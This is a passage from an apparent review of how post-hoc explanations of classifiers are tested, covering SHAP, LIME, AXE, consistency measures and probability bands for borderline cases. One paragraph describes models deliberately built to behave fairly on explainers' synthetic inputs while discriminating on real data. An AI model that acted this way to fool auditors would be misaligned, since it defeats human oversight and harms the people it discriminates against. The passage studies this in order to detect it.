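These findings do not contradict the comparison of individual cases in *Uncertainty Gating*. Mikriukov and colleagues changed the input to a fixed model, while Brunet and colleagues changed the model. Epistemic uncertainty can be a useful warning that an explanation will change with the input and still be a poor warning that it will change with the model. *But Are You Sure?* addresses disagreement between near-optimal models by reporting a set of explanations that includes the best model's explanation with high probability.

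### Confident cases can be unstable too

An explanation method that samples randomly can produce different explanations for the same model and input. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, ran LIME repeatedly on the same cases and found that, for about 94% of them, its explanations varied more at the nearest boundary point than at the case itself. One of the three models they plotted was a logistic regression, which has a flat boundary, so a jagged boundary is probably not the only cause of the variation.

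Madaan and colleagues think a case is unstable when several boundary points are about equally near, because each run may then sample a different part of the boundary. They predicted that a case would be stable if the second-nearest boundary point was at least 5% farther away than the nearest. For LIME and SHAP on two datasets, about 89% of the cases they predicted to be stable were stable, and they correctly predicted 95% of the stable cases. But even a flat boundary has other points immediately beside the nearest one, so the result depends partly on which points the random search finds.

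In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared confident and uncertain cases directly. They kept each model fixed and ran SHAP five times with different random samples of background data, which SHAP uses to fill in the features it treats as missing. Uncertain cases had probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, and confident ones had probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The comparison covered 19 combinations of a model and a dataset, one of which had no confident cases.

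SHAP values fluctuated more for uncertain cases. But they were smaller for confident cases, so small fluctuations could still reorder the features. On Give Me Some Credit, a large set of loan records, the feature rankings varied at least as much for confident cases as for uncertain ones with several kinds of model.

In one confident case, a neural network gave a German loan applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. No feature was among the top three in more than three of the five runs, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This much instability was unusual, as the median applicant in that dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four runs.

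More computation removes much of this instability. On Give Me Some Credit, with the same kind of network, SHAP's top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 background cases, but in 19% with 1,600. On a small diabetes dataset, disagreement almost disappeared when SHAP used all the training data as background. On the German data, some disagreement remained because SHAP also samples combinations of features.

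Hwang and colleagues show that a high predicted probability does not guarantee a stable explanation. But they kept the model and the input fixed when comparing confident and uncertain cases, so they did not test whether a jagged boundary or retraining destabilizes explanations of uncertain cases more than those of confident ones. In separate tests, retraining generally changed explanations more than resampling did on the two small datasets, while resampling changed them more on the two large ones. An auditor should therefore repeat an explanation with a larger sample before attributing its instability to the boundary.

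### Reporting the jaggedness

Any instability within one model that remains after sampling error is removed comes from the model itself. The lender's ripple may be an accident, but while that model is in use, it refuses someone who earns £9,740 and approves someone with the same debt who earns £9,110. The refused applicant has good reason to complain, and an explanation that leaves out the ripple is wrong about the decision. Brunet and colleagues similarly concede that faithful explanations should change when retraining changes the model.

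On this view, an explanation should report how jagged the model's decision boundary is near the input. Günther and colleagues' cards are one way to do this. In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the card recommends saving 100 DM. The advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. According to the card, housing and other credits make no difference, but a change of job might. The card also lists who else would get the same advice, which is similar applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 DM.

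Their card for SHAP plots the SHAP values of a patient's 50 nearest neighbours and shows the doctor how much the prediction could change if, say, the patient's age were different. If that range is very wide, the doctor knows not to treat the SHAP values as the effect of age.

A single decision tree is an easy case because its regions are boxes that one can read directly from its rules. In a more complex model, the region where the advice holds may be too small to be useful. Unlike a counterfactual alone, a card would at least show this.

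Retraining limits this reply because a card describes only one model. Brunet and colleagues warn that explanations may be of little use to applicants who do not know how long that model will stay in use. If the lender retrains every month, a card can explain this month's refusal, but an applicant who needs two years to save the recommended amount will face a different model. The lender would have to test its advice on several retrained models and tell her how often it held for the advice to be dependable.

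## The case for testing explanations on all the inputs a model meets

A lender could also test its explanations on a random sample of the applications it receives. Uncertain cases and jagged stretches of the boundary would then count in proportion to how many applicants fall in or near them. Such a test estimates how often an explanation is right in use, which a test on boundary cases alone cannot do.

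Suppose 5% of the lender's applicants have predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The lender has 10,000 past applications and two explanation methods, X and Y, which both produce simple rules for predicting the model's decisions.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on the 500 uncertain cases | 60% | 90% |
| Agreement on the other 9,500 cases | 99% | 80% |
| Agreement overall | 97% | 80.5% |
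| Errors on uncertain cases | 200 | 50 |
| Errors on other cases | 95 | 1,900 |

Y makes fewer errors on the uncertain cases, but X makes fewer overall, so which method the lender should prefer depends on what the errors cost. If an error about an uncertain case costs c times as much as any other error, X's errors cost 200c + 95 and Y's cost 50c + 1,900. These totals are equal at c ≈ 12, and above that Y's errors cost less.

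A ratio above 12 is plausible if the lender only uses explanations to advise people who narrowly missed a loan, because errors about everyone else do little harm. It is much less plausible for an auditor looking for discrimination, who also needs correct explanations of confident refusals. The mix of applicants matters too, because if errors were equally harmful in uncertain and confident cases, Y would be the better method when more than about 39% of cases were uncertain.

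The lender may not have to choose between X and Y, since it knows each applicant's predicted probability. Using Y for the uncertain cases and X for the rest would raise overall agreement to 98.6%. But two similar applicants, with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.41, would then get explanations from different methods.

A random sample of 200 applications would contain only about ten uncertain cases, too few to measure X's weakness precisely. An auditor can instead test 200 uncertain cases and 200 others, then weight the two results by 0.05 and 0.95. This gives the same overall score on average as random sampling, along with a usable score for the uncertain cases.

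If the lender refused only 2% of applicants, even the rule "it approves everyone" would beat both methods overall. An overall score therefore needs a simple baseline, as in Burger's skill score.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Many explanations do not state a prediction for other inputs, so an auditor cannot simply count agreements. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures for such cases. Let f be the model, e(x) the explanation for input x, and x′ another input drawn at random from those the model receives. Then

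consistency at x = Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)],

sufficiency at x = Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′].

Averaging either measure over the inputs the model receives gives a score for the whole explanation method.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency concerns only the other photographs with that same explanation, while sufficiency concerns every photograph that contains a zebra, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

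An explanation's consistency and sufficiency can differ in practice. Dasgupta and colleagues tested anchors, which are rules meant to cover a region where the model nearly always makes the same prediction. In the census data, the model predicted an income of at most $50,000 for a 38-year-old farm worker. The anchor given for this prediction was the explanation for 2,364 people in the test data, all with the same prediction, so its consistency was 1. But the rule applied to 7,438 people, and the model made that prediction for 7,049 of them, so its sufficiency was 0.95. A stricter anchor had a sufficiency of 0.98 but applied to only 1,690 people.

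Both measures depend on who applies. Suppose the invented lender explains an approval by "income of at least £15,000". The model still refuses people with that income if their debts are large enough. If 2% of applicants at or above that income have such debts, the explanation's sufficiency is 0.98. In a town where 30% do, it is 0.70 for the same model and explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues make the same point about an animal recogniser, whose explanations could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

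One experiment split census data into two populations and compared four explanation methods on each. People earning at most $50,000 had a 75% chance of joining the first population, and everyone else had a 25% chance. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population (0.934), and SHAP had the highest in the second (0.885).

Class balance probably explains part of the difference between the populations. About three quarters of the people in this dataset earn at most $50,000, so roughly 90% of the first population did, compared with half of the second. If the model's predictions followed the same pattern, an uninformative explanation, identical for everyone, would have a consistency of about 0.83 in the first population and 0.5 in the second. The change in ranking is better evidence, because the class balance within each population was the same for all four methods.

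Estimating either measure requires explanations that repeat across inputs. For each sampled input, the estimator finds the other inputs that have the same explanation, or to which that explanation applies, and computes the share that receive the same prediction. An explanation that fits only one input counts as zero. SHAP should have perfect consistency, because its contributions and the fixed starting value add up to the model's output. But exact SHAP values rarely repeat, so the estimate on the census data was only 0.02. Rounding the values coarsely raised it to 0.95.

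Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this problem entirely. They construct two explanation methods that, with probability 1, match each other on every input in any finite sample, even though consistency and sufficiency are both 1 for one method and 0.5 for the other. This is possible because no two inputs in the sample get the same explanation, so there are no inputs with a shared explanation to compare.

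### AXE and the objection to synthetic inputs

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose AXE, a test of whether the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's outputs on real data. It applies to feature attributions for tabular data with two classes.

1. **Select.** AXE takes the n features with the largest attributions for an input, ignoring their signs.
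2. **Find neighbours.** Using only those features, it finds the k most similar cases in the dataset.
3. **Predict.** It predicts the model's output for the input from the model's outputs for those neighbours.
4. **Score.** It repeats this for every input and reports the share of correct predictions.

When the correct explanation isn't known, most other tests alter an input and record how the output changes. Rawal and colleagues object that the altered inputs may be unlike any real case, and that the model's behaviour on them should not affect how a real case is explained.

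They illustrate the problem with a model that predicts class 1 whenever a feature X₁ is positive and ignores a second feature, X₂. The data form four clusters, centred at (±2, ±2). For an input at (2, 2), a small change to either feature leaves the decision the same, so a perturbation test cannot show that X₁ matters. Changes large enough to cross the boundary at X₁ = 0 are more likely to produce inputs unlike the data. AXE avoids this difficulty by using the input's neighbours on each feature. The neighbours on X₁ are nearly all in class 1, while those on X₂ are split between the classes, so an explanation that names X₁ scores about 1 and one that names X₂ scores about 0.5.

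The design of a perturbation test can also favour one explanation method. If the test measures squared error on points scattered around the input, the explanation that scores best is the linear model that minimises this error on those points, which is essentially what LIME builds. This objection applies to many fidelity scores, including the ones Khadka and colleagues used for ABLE.

The main experiment used models that a dishonest owner might build. They based their predictions on a protected feature, such as race or gender, when given real data, but on harmless "foil" features when given the synthetic inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. Rawal and colleagues compared explanations that ranked the protected feature first with explanations that ranked a foil first. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten comparisons. A test that perturbs the important features failed in three,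 and one that perturbs the unimportant features failed in seven. On German credit data, for example, AXE gave the correct explanation 1.00 and the foil 0.68, while the test that perturbs the important features gave them 0.032 and 0.148.

This is good evidence against relying on synthetic inputs when the model's owner may be dishonest. But the experiment suited AXE, because a single feature determined the model's decisions on real data. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) repeats these results without adding an independent test.

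AXE ignores signs, so for the invented lender it gives the false explanation z′ = a + b − 1.7 the same score as the correct formula. Both formulas use income and debt, and both rank income first for A and B. The boundary error reveals the mistake.

AXE is also a poor test for uncertain cases. Even with the correct features, A's neighbours would include similar numbers of approved and refused applicants, so the prediction for A would be little better than chance. If only 5% of applicants are like A, these unreliable predictions hardly affect the overall score.

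A more serious problem is that a feature can predict the model's output without influencing it. If postcode and race are closely related among the applicants, an explanation that lists postcode could score well for a model that uses race, and the foil would then mislead the AXE score too.

### Agreement on the data and agreement everywhere

Testing only on real data can hide large differences between an explanation and the model. In the earlier example, every applicant owes half their annual income, so the lender's score, 2a − b − 1, and the rival score, a + b − 1, give each of them the same decision. As an explanation of the lender's model, the rival score would agree with it perfectly on this data. But if income and debt each ranged from £0 to £100,000, the two scores would give the same decision for only about 70% of the possible combinations.

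*Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of agreement between pairs of models. Its distributional score is the share of real test cases on which two models agree. Its geometric score is the share of 1,000 points, spread evenly across the range of the training data, on which they agree. The paper doesn't compare explanations, but a surrogate is also a model, so the same scores could apply to it.

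A full decision tree and a heavily pruned one were compared on each of 92 datasets, with agreement scored separately on real cases and on evenly spread points. The two scores had a correlation of 0.745, but on several datasets the trees agreed on more than 80% of the real cases and less than 30% of the evenly spread points. No dataset showed the opposite pattern, although it is possible. In a synthetic example, a logistic regression and a decision tree agreed on 95% of the input space but differed by 12 percentage points in accuracy, because many test cases fell in the thin bands where they disagreed.

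Agreement across the whole input space also depends on how that space is bounded and sampled. In the lender's case, extending both ranges to £200,000 raises agreement from 70% to 73% without changing either score. An evenly spread sample gives common and nearly impossible applicants equal weight.

Whether a model's behaviour away from the data matters depends on how people use the explanation. Rawal and colleagues argue that two models which work the same way on real data should get the same explanation, even if they differ elsewhere. That is reasonable for explaining past decisions, but someone who follows advice may become an unusual case. For a refused applicant with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, both scores are −0.1. According to the rival score, another £1,000 of debt would secure the loan, but in the lender's model it would lower the score to −0.2. A test on past applicants could not reveal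 this mistake, because none of them had that combination of income and debt.

### Three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues put the three choices to which they trace conflicts between tests into one formula. For an explanation e of the model's output at x, they write

faithfulness = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with the comparisons ω drawn from a distribution ν.

Here ν is the choice of inputs to compare with x, ℓ is how each response is assessed, and 𝒜 is how the assessments are combined. Eight existing tests have been rewritten in this form. None is a boundary test, but the same three choices can describe the main proposals for boundary tests.

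| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary error in CLEAR | Points where the model's decision changes | Gap between the actual and the estimated change | Share of gaps below 0.25 |
| Prescriptivity in LEAF | The point where the explanation puts the boundary | How close the model's probability is to one half | None, since there is only one point |
| Agreement in use | Real inputs | Whether the explanation and the model give the same class | Average |

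Testing at the boundary is one of several ways to choose comparisons. Shanklin and colleagues don't allow the auditor to use the model's scores to choose comparisons that suit a particular explanation, but they accept reference points fixed independently of the explanation. An auditor should therefore find the boundary points first and use the same ones for every explanation.

US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing an applicant. To find these reasons, official guidance suggests comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and so close to the decision boundary. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a SHAP-like procedure that compares the applicant with an approved profile. They illustrate it with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature, but the procedure also allows a point on the boundary.

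The choice of comparison can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose the invented lender refuses someone with a = 1.2 and b = 2, whose score is −0.6. Compared with a barely approved applicant (a = 1.3, b = 1.4), income accounts for 0.2 of the difference in score and debt for 0.6, so the main reason is debt. Compared with a comfortable applicant (a = 3, b = 1), income accounts for 3.6 and debt for 1.0, so the main reason is income. The first comparison is more useful to someone who wants to qualify. A regulator who wants to know how the lender treats applicants in general would have more reason to use a representative sample.

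### What one explanation can reveal

An explanation can pass a test on real inputs and still contain no information. For example, "The model refused you" is perfectly consistent, because everyone who receives it was refused. But it fails the requirement that an explanation narrow down how the model could plausibly behave. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines this requirement exactly.

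They start with the set of models that the recipient considers possible and keep those that give the right output for the input in question. They then keep only the models for which the explanation would also be valid. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less complex, as measured by its Rademacher complexity:

R(F) = E[max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)].

The xᵢ are n random inputs, and each σᵢ is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. The measure is high if, for almost any random labels, some model g in the set F matches them. An explanation may rule out a few models without lowering the measure, and such an explanation is not informative.

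The exact conditions vary with the kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP values | Any decision tree | The tree's maximum depth |
| Some input with the other class | Any decision tree or continuous function | The tree's maximum depth |
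| The nearest input with the other class | | Only that the model is a decision tree or a continuous function |

The proofs assume numerical features that follow a probability density, bounded model outputs and exactly computed explanations. The favourable results also require the density to be positive everywhere and, for trees of limited depth, a large enough n. The unfavourable results follow from the fact that a sufficiently flexible model can fit any finite set of labels and still produce the required explanation, for example by changing only in a tiny region around the input.

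The last row of the table is an exception to the claim in the paper's title. The exact nearest counterfactual is informative even for very complex models, because it guarantees that no closer input receives a different decision. But search methods usually find a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so they don't provide this guarantee.

The exception also counts against the claim that explanations are most informative for uncertain cases. A's nearest counterfactual guarantees approval only within 0.045 units, while B's guarantees it within 1.79 units, which covers an area 1,600 times as large. Günther and colleagues do not measure how much information an explanation contains, but by this simple comparison B, the confident case, has the more informative counterfactual.

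One could object that an applicant wants to understand one decision, not the whole model. Learning that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan is useful even if the applicant learns nothing about £46,000. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods also run the model on other inputs, and that one cannot judge a method from isolated explanations.

Testing on real inputs can provide some of the missing assurance, however complex the model is. If the lender checks a fixed explanation method on 1,000 randomly chosen applications, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the measured agreement will be within 4.3 percentage points of the true rate at least 95% of the time. This guarantee applies to future applicants as long as they resemble past ones. But it covers only average agreement, so method X could pass easily while being wrong about two in five of the uncertain cases.

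## Whether a probability threshold finds the cases near the boundary

The lender would notice method X's weakness only by testing uncertain cases separately, so it needs a rule for picking them out. The usual rule is to run the model on many inputs and keep those whose predicted probability falls within a chosen band. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probability anyway. But researchers have chosen very different bands, often without giving a reason, and a band that captures the cases near one model's boundary can miss those near another's.

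### The bands in use

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, looked for texts that might be passed from a classifier to a person by selecting those whose most probable class had a probability below 0.7. For a separate test on confident predictions, they required a probability above 0.9. They list both thresholds among their settings without justifying them. With two classes, the 0.7 threshold selects texts for which each class has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

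Hwang and colleagues counted predicted probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 as uncertain when they compared the stability of SHAP for uncertain and confident cases. One experiment on whether explanations help people used 0.35 to 0.70. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) instead describes selecting cases by entropy, above 0.7 for high uncertainty and below 0.3 for low, to keep the two groups clearly apart. With two classes and entropy in bits, the high-uncertainty group includes every case with a probability between about 0.19 and 0.81.

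In *Beyond Binary Cutoffs*, Cha, Oh and colleagues (2026) give a reason for their band of 20% to 90%. They studied 1,000 emergency patients with suspected kidney stones, 85% of whom had one. With stones that common, a prediction of 50% is already strong evidence against a stone, and they chose 20% as the lower limit because it is a large fall from 85%. The band left 42% of patients unresolved, and a narrower one, from 30% to 85%, left 38%. They warn against using either band elsewhere. They project that a prediction of at least 90% would be right 94% of the time in their own group, but only 65% of the time where 40% of patients have stones.

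In *Binary classification models with "Uncertain" predictions* (2017), Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues looked for the best width by widening the band step by step from 0.49–0.51 to 0.3–0.7 and measuring the error on the cases outside it each time. The error kept falling as the band grew, and no width stood out as best. The share of cases inside the band depended on the model as much as on the width. On 4,335 chemical compounds, the 0.4–0.6 band contained 12% of the cases under a logistic regression and 23% under a random forest. The 0.3–0.7 band contained 26% and 46%, so the rule that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used would have labelled nearly half the compounds "uncertain" under the random forest.

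### How one experiment chose its borderline wines

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, describe in unusual detail how they selected their cases. Their participants played quality inspectors who accepted a wine if they thought its quality score was above 50 out of 100. A program predicted the score from five chemical measurements, two of which were uncertain. Wang and colleagues wanted to imitate a system that passes a case to a person when its confidence is low, so they looked for wines close to the threshold.

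1. **Vary.** They added random noise to each wine's measurements to create 50 hypothetical versions.
2. **Filter.** They kept versions with a predicted score between 40 and 60, provided that the prediction fell on the same side of 50 as the true score.
3. **Spread.** They grouped the remaining versions by similarity and sampled from every group.

This produced 34 wines, four for practice and 30 for the experiment. Inspectors should have rejected half of them.

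The predicted score is an estimate of quality, not a probability, so a band of 40 to 60 here is unrelated to a band of 0.4 to 0.6 elsewhere. The band also gives little information about the wines that participants saw, whose scores were on average only 1.95 points from the threshold. The threshold was the average score, and the program's uncertainty interval included it for 29 of the 30 wines.

The filter on correctness is harder to defend, because systems often get real borderline cases wrong. A calibrated loan model would be wrong about 47.5% of applicants with A's probability. In this experiment, anyone who always copied the program's verdict made no mistakes, although the instructions warned that it might be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that participants made better decisions when the explanation gave less weight to the uncertain measurements. That result may depend on the program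 always being right. The experiment also had no clear-cut wines for comparison, so it cannot show that explanations matter more for borderline ones. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, by contrast, chose their texts so that half were misclassified.

### The same boundary on a different scale

If the lender multiplies its model's score by 5, no decision changes, because 5z is positive exactly when z is. But A's score rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and A's probability from 0.525 to 0.622, so A leaves the 0.4–0.6 band although it is still 0.045 from the boundary. The table gives the greatest distance from the boundary, in units of £10,000, at which each band still includes an applicant.

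| Band | Original score | Score multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| 0.35 to 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.076 |
| Top class below 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.076 |
| Entropy above 0.7 bits | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Recalibration has the same effect, though for a better reason. Temperature scaling with a constant of 2 doubles every distance in the middle column. A badly overconfident network gives few intermediate probabilities, so recalibrating it can fill a band that was almost empty without moving the boundary. Two studies of the same network could test different cases because one selected them before recalibration and the other after.

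Some corrections also shift the scores. If the lender subtracts 0.5 from every score but keeps its old decisions, the boundary moves from a probability of 0.5 to 0.378, and A's probability becomes 0.401.

With two classes, ranking the cases by how close their scores are to the boundary avoids the problem of scale. The same 500 applications come out closest whether or not the lender multiplies the scores by 5. The lender still has to decide how many applications to count as near the boundary.

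### Centring the band on the threshold in use

If the lender approves only applicants with p ≥ 0.7, it refuses everyone in the 0.4–0.6 band. The nearest of them is 0.20 from the new boundary, more than four times A's distance from the original boundary. An auditor who used that band would test no approvals and no cases close to the new boundary.

A probability band from 0.6 to 0.8 surrounds the new boundary, but it extends farther into the approved side (0.24) than the refused side (0.20) because the logistic curve is flatter towards 1. Taking equal steps in the score on either side of the boundary gives a band of about 0.61 to 0.78. Using score units also helps with extreme thresholds, since a probability band of 0.1 either side of 0.95 would run past 1.

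A case in the middle of the probability range can be far from any point where a decision changes. If a hospital used the kidney-stone cut-offs, which Cha and colleagues advise against without further testing, its treatment of a patient would change at 20% and at 90%. A prediction of 55% would be uncertain but far from both cut-offs.

Krstajic and colleagues tried probability bands centred on thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. Setting aside the cases inside these bands never improved the model's accuracy on both classes at once. This counts against using such a band to reduce errors, but not against using one to find inputs near the boundary.

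### Three or more classes

With two classes, ranking cases by the top probability, the entropy or the gap between the two highest scores gives the same order, as *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) notes for a two-class set of bird photographs. With three classes the rankings can disagree, because two inputs with the same top probability can differ in entropy and in the gap between their two highest scores.

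| | (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) | (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two highest probabilities | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Gap between the two highest scores | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.24 | 1.52 |

A "below 0.7" rule treats these inputs alike. Entropy ranks the second as more uncertain, which is right in the sense that three classes are still plausible. But the first is closer to the boundary, because its decision will change if the second-highest score rises by 0.02 relative to the highest. The gap between the top two scores is therefore the better measure for finding cases near the boundary.

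Rescaling the scores can even reverse the order of two inputs by top probability. Halving the scores in the table gives top probabilities of 0.43 and 0.40, so the second input looks less confident. Doubling them gives 0.51 and 0.63, so the first input looks less confident. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, write that temperature scaling leaves this ranking unchanged, which is always true with two classes but can fail with three.

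The nearest boundary may also not involve the correct class. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni mention a scientific abstract to which their classifier gave a probability of 0.48 for physics and 0.07 for the correct class, computer science. The only other class, mathematics, must have had about 0.45, so the smallest change that flips the decision probably leads to mathematics. An explanation of that boundary could be accurate without showing why the classifier missed computer science.

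### Confidence and distance in deep networks

Probability does not always match distance to the boundary as closely as it does in the lender's model. Suppose a decision tree gives everyone with an income of at least £15,000 a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.2. An applicant with an income of £15,001 would be refused if they earned £2 less, but nobody has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the gap between a classifier's two highest scores tracks an image's distance from the decision boundary. They tested 32 image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means learning from images altered to fool them. For each of 10,000 test images, they measured distance by searching for the smallest change to the pixels that altered the decision. They then compared the images' rankings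 by distance and by score gap using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

The correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.85 for 30 of the networks and was 0.43 and 0.28 for the other two. At 0.85, the image with the smaller gap was also closer to the boundary in more than nine out of ten pairs. At 0.28, this was true of fewer than two pairs in three. The difference matters a lot when the gap is used to select images near the boundary. To catch 95% of the images within a small fixed distance of it, Ngnawé and colleagues had to accept 12% of the more distant images with the best network and 83% with the worst. A network's accuracy under attack did not predict how strong the correlation would be, so one has to measure it for each network.

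Where the correlation was weak, a small second network, trained on the first network's internal features, estimated the distance to the boundary. This raised the two low correlations to 0.62 and 0.57.

A probability threshold is less suited to ordinary networks, which are trained without adversarial examples. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) infers that most photographs lie close to the boundary in these networks, because tiny, deliberately chosen changes easily fool them. Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that distance to the boundary means much in such a network, since every image is vulnerable. A photograph with a probability of 0.99 may be one imperceptible change away from another class, and a threshold that selects uncertain cases will miss it.

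The band may do better if "near the boundary" refers to ordinary changes rather than the worst possible one. Kalita and Singh rotated, blurred, compressed and otherwise mildly altered images, and proved a simple condition for any such change:

if the decision flips, then gap ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖,

where the gap is between the two highest scores for the original image and ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of the change in the scores. An image with a wide gap can therefore flip only if a mild alteration moves its scores a long way. In 201 evaluations, scores based on how well predictions survived these alterations were worse on average than the plain top probability at detecting the classifier's mistakes on clean images, despite taking 8 to 15 times the computation for one family of networks.

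Low confidence was a poor way to find images that had been tampered with. The survival score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top probability. An AUC below 0.5 means that the attacked images tended to have higher top probabilities than the clean ones, so an auditor who selected images by low confidence would mostly miss them.

### Close to the boundary, ambiguous or unfamiliar

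In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of methods for explaining models that analyse tissue slides, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) separate three problems that a low probability can conceal. A case is unstable if it lies close to the decision boundary, and a counterfactual shows how small a change would alter its predicted class. It is ambiguous if the most similar training cases have conflicting labels, which one can check by looking at those cases. It is out-of-distribution if no training case resembles it, which a score based on the distance to labelled examples can detect.

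An applicant to the invented lender can be near the boundary, unlike past applicants, or ambiguous without being the other two. An applicant with an income of £400,000 and debts of £790,000 is exactly on the boundary, but the lender has probably never seen anyone like them. With debts of £100,000 instead, the same applicant gets a probability of almost 1 and is just as unfamiliar. If half the past applicants with B's income and debt failed to repay, B's case is ambiguous whatever probability the model gives.

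In the image classifier that *ShiftGuard* (2026) examines, the rank correlation between low confidence and distance from the centres of the training classes was only about 0.39. This measure of distance was crude, and a better one might agree more closely with confidence. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) gives an example of an image that was both near a boundary and far from the training images. In the network's internal features, it was 0.37 from the nearest boundary and 2.14 from the region that the training images span.

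A case can be close to the boundary for more than one reason. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) compares several models on the same data. For heart-failure patients, the models agreed on where the boundary was, and all the ambiguous patients were on it. In a set of telescope readings, the models also disagreed about some cases. Even for the heart patients, the method could not distinguish a truly borderline patient from one in a region with few records.

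Krstajic and colleagues distinguish "50:50" cases from "don't know" cases. One of Cha and colleagues' patients, a 67-year-old man with a predicted probability of 53.5%, is clearly a "50:50" case. His age and kidney function were strong evidence for a stone, while two signs of infection or inflammation were strong evidence against one. Cha and colleagues recommend a scan for such a patient because more bedside tests would add little.

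A probability band can also miss cases whose predicted class would change if the model were retrained. Krstajic and colleagues retrained a random forest many times, leaving out one compound each time. The drug memantine had a probability of 0.70 in the original forest, but between 0.42 and 0.75 in the retrained ones. Indoramin started at 0.60 and stayed between 0.54 and 0.67. Only memantine's predicted class changed, even though its original prediction looked more certain. The paper reports that such pairs were not rare.

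### Other ways to choose the cases

The most direct alternative to a probability threshold is to search for the boundary, as LocalSurrogate, DBA and ABLE do. The distance to the boundary is then based on the model's decisions and doesn't depend on how the model scales its probabilities. But the search requires running the model many times for each input, and it may miss the nearest boundary point. The points it finds are also artificial, which again raises the objection that no real applicant will ever resemble them.

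*Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) builds on methods that generate synthetic inputs where a two-class network has low confidence. It selects a few representative inputs, called prototypes, from the decision boundary and explains each with GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the network's gradients. The inputs formed distinct, compact groups, so a few prototypes could summarise several different ways in which the network is uncertain. Generating inputs helps when real uncertain cases are rare. It also avoids part of the scaling problem, because an input with a probability of exactly 0.5 stays at 0.5 when the lender multiplies its scores. But the groups consist of generated inputs, and real borderline applicants may be distributed quite differently.

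A lender can also keep the probability band but base its width on the possible error in the data. Suppose applicants' figures for income and debt can each be off by up to £1,000. These errors can change the score by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so they could change the decision only for applicants with scores between −0.3 and 0.3, or probabilities between 0.43 and 0.57. If the lender multiplies the score by 5, the band becomes 0.18 to 0.82 but contains the same applicants.

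Kalita and Singh's condition extends this idea to neural networks. One alters a sample of images, records √2 times the largest change in the scores for each, and finds the level that 95% of these values fall below. For a new image from the same source, there is at most about a 5% chance that its gap exceeds this level and a mild alteration still flips its predicted class. The method doesn't require correct labels for the sample, and the guarantee held in all 84 of their runs. The condition only shows which images are safe to leave out, since many images with gaps below the level may never flip either.

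A fourth option is to drop the band and report the explanations' fidelity for each range of predicted probability. Cha and colleagues present their model's results this way. Of the patients with predictions below 50%, 34% had stones, compared with 70% of those between 50% and 70%, 77% of those between 70% and 85%, and 91% of those above 85%. If fidelity were reported in the same way, readers could see whether it declines near the threshold and could apply a band of their own. The estimates would be imprecise for small groups. The 50–70% group had only 79 patients, so an agreement rate of 80% in that group would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

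Cases in separate groups can share an explanation. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, consider explanations that list enough features to guarantee a decision. In their example, a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.2 guarantee that a model will call a flower *Iris setosa*. This explanation covers both a flower with a probability of 0.02 for the other species and one with a probability of 0.49. Their method starts with all the flower's features and drops one only if the model's confidence stays at or above a chosen level for every input that fits the remaining features. They set this level in score units.

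### Reporting the selection

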